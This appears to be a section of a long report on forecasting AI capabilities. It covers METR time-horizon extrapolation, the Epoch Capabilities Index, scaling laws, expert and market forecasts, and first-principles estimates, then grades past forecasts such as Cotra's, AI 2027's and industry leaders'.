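1. Time skilled people on a set of tasks. The first version had 170, from decisions that take a second to software projects that take 30 hours. A task's length, *t*, is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded.
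2. Run each AI model about eight times on every task and record each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, fit a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of task length: *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))). The number β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Read off the 50% point. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon.
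5. Plot the logarithm of *h* against the release dates of the leading models, fit a straight line and extend it.

The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimate at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

One example is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave it a 50% horizon of about 4.8 hours. The end of 2026 is about 400 days after its release.

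With a doubling time of 196 days, there is time for 2.04 doublings, which gives 4.8 × 2^2.04 ≈ 20 hours, or half a working week. With a doubling time of 89 days, there is time for 4.5 doublings, which gives about 109 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

The slower rate is based on models since 2019, and the faster one only on models since 2024. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks, which METR revised in January 2026. The table shows what each version implies for the end of 2026, always starting from 4.8 hours.

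| Models in the trend | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days, 20 hours | 196 days, 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days, 26 hours | 131 days, 40 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days, 61 hours | 89 days, 109 hours |

On the revised tasks, the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The line is steeper because horizons fell at the start of the period and rose at the end. The top row hardly changed, partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and kept their original scores.

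Statistics alone can't determine which period to use. A long period smooths out chance variation but includes years when developers trained models differently, while a short one reflects current methods but contains few models. Kwa and colleagues faced this problem when estimating the date AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The trend since 2019 gave a central estimate of mid-2029. The 2024–2025 trend gave a probability of about half that it would happen in late 2026 or 2027, but they had little confidence in this trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

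The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR asks readers to take it literally. Even with the slower doubling time, that interval becomes 7 to 84 hours by the end of 2026. This example starts from the latest model, so one unusually good model would raise the whole forecast. Extending the fitted line is safer.

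The method projects growth without explaining it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the data. METR finds that an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR does not try to fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because growth has not yet slowed and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore needs other evidence for when it will happen. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which is included in their calculated ranges.

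### Projecting a composite index

A benchmark stops measuring progress once the best models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them, much as an examiner might compare students who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the calculation behind it:

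expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

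Projecting the index is simple because the best score has risen in a fairly straight line. If it keeps rising at the recent rate of 14 points a year, it will go from the current record of 174 to 188 in late 2027 and 202 in late 2028. This projection, too, depends on the period used to estimate the rate, since Ho and colleagues found that progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024. At half the recent rate, the best score would be 181 in late 2027 and 188 in late 2028.

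One way to interpret a score of 188 is to use the formula to convert it into expected benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

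Neither benchmark is much use for a forecast from late 2026. The formula predicts that a model at 174 would score about 91% on WeirdML and a model at 188 about 97%. A forecaster needs a benchmark with a difficulty near 188, but the difficulty of such benchmarks is the hardest to estimate because few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make its predicted scores too low.

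Forecasters can also convert the index into a time horizon. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, a little slower than METR's latest estimate of once every 3.6 months.

Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship more formally, on their own scale:

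time horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability on this scale rose by 0.55 a year, and extending that trend for three years gave about 4.4 in October 2028. The forecast gives this as a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, since the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4. Those 1,900 hours are 11 weeks of work around the clock, or nearly a year of full-time work for one person. Reading "17 weeks" as working weeks would therefore understate the forecast several times.

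In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126 and solved 1% of the problems on a mock mathematics competition, while GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and solved about 90%. If the recent rate continues, the best model of late 2028 will be 28 points above today's best, slightly more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, gains of the same number of points may not be equally useful.

A single number also hides differences between models. In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini both scored about 142, but one got 10% and the other 19% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly solves this by recalculating each model's capability from benchmarks in one field, such as software engineering or mathematics. A software company would do better to project the software engineering version.

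The index can give early warning that a trend has changed. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But their method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so a forecaster should look for other evidence before raising a forecast.

### From computing power to test scores

Trend methods rest on the assumption that whatever has driven progress will continue. With scaling methods, forecasters try to model the causes. They predict a model's loss from the computing power a developer plans to use for training and the efficiency of its algorithms, then convert the loss into benchmark scores.

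Researchers understand the link between computing power and loss well. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known formula in 2022:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and *A* and *B* are constants. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If a developer divides it well between model size and training text, ten times as much computing power removes about 30% of the loss above *E*. Developers fit such curves to small training runs and use them to predict the loss of large ones. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

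Predicting test scores from the loss is much harder. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained one reason in 2024, using multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%. After more training, the right answer rises to 40%, which lowers the loss, but the wrong one rises to 45%. The model now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes, which the loss does not show. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results and found that scores followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely.

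Another difficulty is that a forecast of pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can greatly raise a model's scores.

Ho and colleagues avoid the loss altogether and relate computing power directly to capability:

capability = *k* × ln(training computing power) + *b*

Here *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training method and differ mainly in size. Their central estimates are 0.168 for *k* and a rise in *b* of 0.297 a year. If computing power grows fourfold a year, capability rises by 0.168 × ln 4 + 0.297 ≈ 0.53 a year, close to the 0.55 they observed. If computing power stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 a year.

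The agreement with the observed trend is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because *b* was chosen to match past progress. Using Llama 2 alone gives 0.54 a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.57. But if computing power stopped growing, the estimates would be 0.26 with Llama 2 and 0.40 with Llama 3.1. The method is therefore least certain when the supply of chips, electricity or money is about to change, which is when forecasters most need it. These Llama models also date from 2023 and 2024, before most developers trained models to reason at length.

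### Asking experts, forecasters and markets

People can consider things that trend lines leave out, such as a new training method or a planned law. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI researchers, company staff, economists and policy specialists. Because the panel's membership stays largely the same, a change in its answers usually means members have changed their minds.

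A forecasting question needs an answer that everyone will accept later. "Will AI be able to do most office work by 2028?" is a poor question because people could argue about the answer indefinitely. A better question is what the highest score of any public model will be on a named benchmark on 31 December 2027, according to a named organisation. Organisers usually ask for a range as well, for instance one that the forecaster thinks the result has a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of exceeding. A question about a benchmark that is nearly solved, or that its developer later revises, may be of little use by the time it closes.

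Superforecasters are people with an unusually good forecasting record. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The project gave the name to about the top 2% of its participants. Most superforecasters are not AI specialists. Because most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, their record is more relevant to a 12-month forecast than to a 24-month one.

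A group forecast can depend on how organisers combine the individual answers. If three people put the chance of an event at 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30% and the median is 20%. Another common method converts each probability to odds and takes the geometric mean, which gives 26%. Some organisers then move the result further from 50%, on the theory that each person knows something the others don't. This adjustment is harder to justify for AI, because many forecasters look at the same METR and Epoch AI charts.

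In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful. But buying a two-year contract ties up money for two years, so a trader may not bother to correct a small error in the price. One person can also easily move the price in a market with few traders.

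Expert judgement can change quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their forecasts five days after METR published its review of Anthropic. They forecast when AI will be so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Previously, the team member who expected the fastest progress gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress.

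The new evidence was important, but it came from one company, and the doubling in speed was only a central estimate. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anyone who uses a forecast like this should find out what caused the latest change and whether their other forecasts rely on the same evidence.

### Reasoning from the human brain

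For tasks that current AI cannot do at all, there is no trend to extend. Every score is near zero, and Erdil notes that a straight line through such scores could put success decades or even centuries away. He suggests starting from the brain instead, because it proves that a system with limited resources can do the task. By his estimate, the following would be enough to match it:

1. About 10^15 operations a second while working, which is roughly what the brain performs.
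2. About 10^24 operations for training. A person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, and 10^9 × 10^15 = 10^24.
3. As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.
4. A learning algorithm as good as the brain's. It must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to contain it, and evolution must have found it with far fewer than 10^45 operations, a limit that Erdil takes from thermodynamics.

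Developers can already meet the first three conditions for most tasks, so they lack only the algorithm. Nobody knows how much computing it will take to find one. Erdil estimates that developers have used 10^26 to 10^30 operations in total so far, and he assumes that the total needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between that amount and 10^45. He expects the total used to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three steps. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 steps to 10^45, so the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

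Erdil considers 10% too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing power than the brain does. The figure also depends heavily on the limits he chose. Starting from 10^26 gives 16% before halving, and lowering the upper limit from 10^45 to 10^40 gives 30%. His 20%, spread evenly over the five years to 2030, is about 4% over 12 months and 8% over 24.

This estimate is too rough to predict what a company should expect next year, but it is a reason not to treat the list of tasks AI can do today as final. Erdil also uses the argument to predict that AI will first learn tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has given people little advantage. He expects AI to learn scientific reasoning before perception and movement, which evolution has refined for much longer. Eloundou's team, by contrast, found that jobs requiring scientific skills were less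 exposed to language models.

Reasoning of this kind has produced much earlier dates for human-level AI than extrapolation has. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second. He assumed that chips would keep improving at their usual rate and predicted human-level AI for 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much progress they had seen in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away.

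### Signs of what is coming

Developers test and use new models before releasing them, so what their staff can do with them now is a guide to what customers will be able to do some months later. Outsiders rarely see this internal use directly, and METR's review of Anthropic shows that even those who do may be unsure how to interpret it.

Statements by staff are easier to obtain but less reliable. Anthropic employees estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra checks whether this is plausible, given that overall progress has only doubled in speed. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall speed. Research on algorithms needs labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four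 to nine times as productive, which is the square of that speedup. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because the easiest discoveries come first.

Her result is close to what the staff say, but it depends on her assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. By her calculation, a figure like 12 is consistent with progress that is only twice as fast, which is a good reason not to put that figure straight into a forecast of capabilities. Company statements to investors deserve more weight than interviews, because misleading investors can have legal consequences. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress.

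Data centre construction allows forecasts further ahead, because a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build. Suppose a new site will let a developer train a model with ten times as much computing power. By the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, this adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 to capability, or about nine points on the ECI, which is equivalent to eight months of progress at the recent rate.

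A forecaster should not add those nine points to a projected trend, because the trend already includes years of rapid growth in computing power. An announced data centre changes the forecast only if it means computing power will grow faster or slower than before. Data centres also open late, and the owner may use the chips to serve customers instead of training new models.

### Combining the methods into a range

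| Method | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Good for software tasks | Result depends mostly on the period chosen |
| ECI | Good for broad progress | Few benchmarks are hard enough to interpret it |
| Scaling | Adds little if spending continues as before | Useful if chips, power or money may run short |
| Panels and markets | Good for questions with a clear answer | Weaker, because feedback is slow and benchmarks may be obsolete |
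| First principles | A small chance of new abilities | About twice that chance |
| Early signals | Useful, because unreleased models may be on sale by then | Mainly data centres |

Forecasters can start from the current time horizon for software tasks, about 40 hours, and use the other methods to choose plausible growth rates. The table below extends that horizon at four rates. For comparison, a working year is about 2,000 hours.

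| Doubling time | Reason for using it | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Progress returns to the 2019–2025 trend | 130 hours | 430 hours |
| 4.3 months | The ECI continues at its recent rate | 280 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 estimate holds | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| 89 days | Progress returns to the fastest measured trend, perhaps because AI speeds up research | 690 hours | 12,000 hours |

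The fastest rate gives a forecast about five times as high as the slowest after 12 months, and about 27 times as high after 24 months. The 40-hour figure may also be wrong, perhaps by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for a systematic error in the human times.

If the two errors are independent, they combine like this, where *a* is the factor for the growth rate and *b* the factor for the starting point:

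combined factor = *e*^√((ln *a*)² + (ln *b*)²)

For December 2027, the forecasts from the four rates lie within a factor of 2.3 of their midpoint, 300 hours. The combined factor of 3.2 gives a range of roughly 90 to 1,000 hours. For December 2028, the forecasts lie within a factor of 5.2 of their midpoint, about 2,300 hours, and the combined range is about 350 to 14,000 hours. Better measurement of current models would therefore narrow the 12-month forecast considerably but the 24-month forecast only slightly.

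These ranges have no exact probability, because the four rates are not a random sample. A reader can reasonably treat the ranges as covering about 80% of the possibilities and adjust them when a panel or market with a good record disagrees. Agreement between the time horizon and the ECI should not narrow the ranges much. Lewis argues that the acceleration both measures showed in 2024 may come from a shared flaw, since people design benchmarks with existing models in mind.

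To plan with the result, a company should also convert it to its own kind of work. If OpenAI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes on real work grows at the rates in the table, it will be between 50 minutes and four and a half hours in December 2027, and between three hours and two working weeks in December 2028. The low end of each range is the safer basis for a plan, because Naam found that this internal horizon has grown slowly in recent months. A company that records which of its own tasks each new model completes will soon have better data for this conversion than any public benchmark.

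## How accurate have capability forecasts been?

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published predictions about AI for the end of the year. The longest time horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that the long-run growth rate would have raised this to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She suspected that growth had sped up, so her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

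Five weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. At the long-run rate, the best model would not have reached 12 hours until August. Because the estimate's confidence interval was so wide, Cotra did not take it literally and gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR's test had 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months left, she no longer believed AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. In early March she raised her forecast to over 100 hours.

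She also gave a reason why very long tasks might soon stop being a barrier. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but a team can split a project that would take one person a month into parts and work on them at the same time. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that consistently does 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

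According to Faisal, METR found in November that models such as GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours. That is 1.7 times the median of Cotra's January forecast and at the very top of its range, but less than half of her March figure. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, which suggests about 80 hours. The January forecast was therefore too low by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.3, and the March forecast currently looks too high.

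METR's own staff also forecast too low. In an informal poll in late 2025, ten of them gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, and twelve gave an average of 68% that it would pass 16 hours. These answers imply a median slightly above 20 hours. The best measured model at the time had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, so reaching 20 hours required nearly three doublings in about 13 months. One reader objected that this was far above the trend. The staff also thought there was only about a 60% chance that METR would be able to report a comparable number.

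Changes in measurement make these forecasts harder to score. In March METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A forecast of 24 hours on the old scale could therefore mean as little as 19 hours on the corrected one, which would make Cotra's January forecast slightly worse. The November tasks are also new, so nobody can say exactly how November's models would have scored on the test she had in mind.

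### Cotra's other predictions for 2026

In the same January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that the best ECI score would rise from 154 to 169, almost exactly what the recent rate of 15.5 points a year implied. The record is now 174, five points above her forecast. Revisions to the index may explain some of the difference. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published by Epoch AI, gave GPT-6 Astra 166, while Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it 169.

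She also chose ten tasks, two in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She checked them in August with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
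|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
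| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. It was unclear whether AI had met Cotra's journal-paper milestone. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some mathematicians and others doubted that it could explain a proof well enough to write the paper unaided. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She cautioned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

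AI had made the least progress on planning a wedding, which takes months of dealing with caterers, guests and photographers. Cotra thinks AI's weak reliability and judgement would cause serious problems in a real project of that size. A forecaster who looked only at mathematics would have thought she was much too cautious.

### Older forecasts of benchmark scores were far too low

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict AI's performance one year ahead. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The median forecast for June 2022 was 13%, but the actual score was 50%. The forecasters did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where they predicted 57% and the best model reached 67.5%.

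The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with superforecasters and specialists, and published its scoring of the near-term questions in September 2025. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Outcome by summer 2025 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
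| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their models had reached it. One outcome that forecasters had given a 9% chance is weak evidence of a flaw in their forecasts, but four underestimates of AI progress suggest a shared error. The four aren't independent tests, however, because two measure mathematics and the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

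The two groups were about equally accurate over all the tournament's near-term questions, including those on climate and other technologies. The superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. They had good records on politics and economics, where assuming that little will change is often sensible.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers much less to score, because it began in 2025 and many of its questions run to 2027, 2030 or 2040. In its first results, from November 2025, experts gave about a 23% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI can do things like compress years of research into days.

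In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) covers a more recent period, the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to treat "six months" from a chief executive as six to 18 months. He also underestimated progress himself, because it was faster than the figures he gave in March 2025 for a continuation of the trend to the end of 2026.

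### AI 2027 ran ahead of events, then events caught up in one respect

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress in 2025–2027 in enough detail to be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, compared each quantity's actual change with its predicted change. For example, if a score was predicted to rise by 20 points and rose by 13, progress was at 65% of the predicted pace.

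Their overall figure for the quantitative predictions was about 65%, and they judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace. Averaging the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026, after getting more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%. The authors graded their own predictions, but a score below 100% on their main measure suggests they weren't generous.

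One large miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. A commenter in tdo's forum thread pointed out in August 2025 that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the end of that month. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August, roughly half the predicted gain.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The scenario was too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025, but a single review, by METR of Anthropic in November, suggests it was too pessimistic about how soon AI would speed up research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is now speeding up AI progress by about 1.7 times, a level the scenario didn't predict until five months later.

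The forecasters' own expectations have also changed a good deal. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Naam considers the scenario much further from reality. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the tasks it predicted AI could do by now are 111 times as long as those OpenAI's models can do in the company's real work, and 114 times as long as those Google's models can do. But the scenario extends METR's trend, which is based on tidier tasks. It therefore looks somewhat early as a forecast of benchmark results, but badly wrong as a forecast of what AI can do in an office.

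*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was about the industry rather than how good the best AI would be.

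### Forecasts that ran too high

Many well-informed people overestimated how much AI would progress in 2025. In December 2024, Cotra answered AI Digest's survey about the year ahead, and her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, other participants also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. But scores on Cybench, a hacking test, rose faster than participants had predicted.

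Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, describes a similar experience in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonable arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. His forecast for 2026 was too low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

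Company leaders made bolder claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September and marked four as missed. They failed for different reasons:

- In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. This was an error about capability, since no model of 2025 came close in every field.
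- In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did arrive, especially for programming, but few companies changed much. That was largely an error about use.
- In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The share depends both on how good AI is and on how many programmers let it do the work.

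Amodei's forecast came true at his company, but late. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. That was 18 months after Amodei made the forecast, the outer limit of Todd's rule. Most companies adopt AI coding tools more slowly than the companies that make them.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, also mixed a claim about capability with one about jobs when he said in 2016 that "we should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. By 2021 AI matched specialists in some narrow tests of scan reading, but it had not replaced them. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper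 that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing.

Better image analysis would not have eliminated radiologists' jobs anyway. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that, according to one study, radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spend the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans. Anyone planning a hospital's staffing around Hinton's remark also needed to forecast what would happen to that other work.

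The main problem with driverless cars was reliability. A car that drives well 99% of the time is still too dangerous to leave unsupervised, so impressive demonstrations misled people about when driverless cars would arrive. In April 2019, Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have autonomous taxis in 2020, with over a million suitable cars on the road. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee supervising in each car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in one carefully mapped area of Phoenix.

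Forecasts can also underestimate how much AI will be used. Cotra's largest miss for 2025 was on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She predicted an annual rate of about $17 billion that December, up from $4.5 billion, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She had underestimated demand even though she overestimated progress on benchmarks. The starting figure may have been too low, since a friend of hers estimated $6.4 billion, but even from there revenue grew nearly fivefold. For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion.

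### No change, the recent trend, or the experts?

A forecaster who has no time to study AI could assume that capabilities will stay the same, extend the previous year's trend, or use the median forecast from a group of experts. Few published forecasts allow a fair comparison of these rules. The table shows four cases.

| Measure and period | No change | Recent trend | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
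| Time horizon, November 2025 to November 2026 | 4.8 hours | 31 hours | 20 to 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| ECI, November 2025 to November 2026 | 154 | About 169 | 169 | 174 |
| MATH, August 2021 to June 2022 | 7% | – | 13% | 50% |
| Time horizon, February 2025 to November 2026 | 1 hour | 8 to 128 hours | – | About 40 hours |

The trend in the first row is Greenblatt's estimate from August 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year. At that rate, it doubles 2.7 times in 365 days, which takes it from 4.8 hours to 4.8 × 2^2.7 ≈ 31 hours. The forecasters in that row are the METR staff and Cotra. Cotra is the only forecaster in the second row, and she deliberately followed the trend, so her forecast doesn't test whether experts can improve on it.

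Over one year, extending the recent trend gave the smallest error. Its forecast of the time horizon was too low by a factor of about 1.3, while the forecasters were too low by a factor of 1.7 to 2. This difference doesn't show that trends beat experts, because the 40-hour figure could itself be wrong by more than either error. The no-change rule more clearly failed, because its forecast was too low by a factor of eight, far more than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler gives for errors in the human times.

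Over 21 months, the no-change rule was too low by a factor of 40, and the trend forecast depended on who measured the trend. METR's main estimate in March 2025, a doubling every seven months since 2019, would have given a forecast of 8 hours. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, METR had also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. That faster rate implies 18 to 128 hours, a range that includes the actual result, but only six data points supported the rate. Greenblatt later calculated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024, which gives 11 hours. No comparable expert median exists for these 21 months.

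Forecasting much faster growth than the trend can be as inaccurate as forecasting none. In April 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 64%. A forecast that it would stay there would have been 11 points too low by August, while *AI 2027*'s forecast was 10 points too high. For questions about how AI is used, assuming no change has sometimes been the best choice. It would have been more accurate than Hinton's forecast about radiologists' jobs and Musk's about robotaxis in 2020, but it would have failed completely on AI companies' revenue.

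These cases are a small, non-random sample. Progress sped up during most of the periods in the table, so any method that extrapolates from the past gives forecasts that are too low, though it would give forecasts that are too high in a slowdown. People also tend to forecast results on benchmarks where AI is improving, and forecasters who publish their scores are probably more careful than those who don't. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is unusual in having graded all 69 of its year-ahead predictions since 2018. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The predictions cover business and politics as well as capability. They came without probabilities, so the 48% success rate could reflect either poor judgement or a preference for bold predictions.

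## Does adoption matter more than better models?

Forecasters who assume today's AI can defend that choice better by arguing that adoption is slow than by pointing to a shortage of data. If businesses need many years to reorganise around a new technology, the economy of the next few years will depend mostly on AI that already exists, and forecasts that leave out better models will be only slightly less accurate. Some economists add that the work AI can't do will limit growth, however good AI becomes at everything else.

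### Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity

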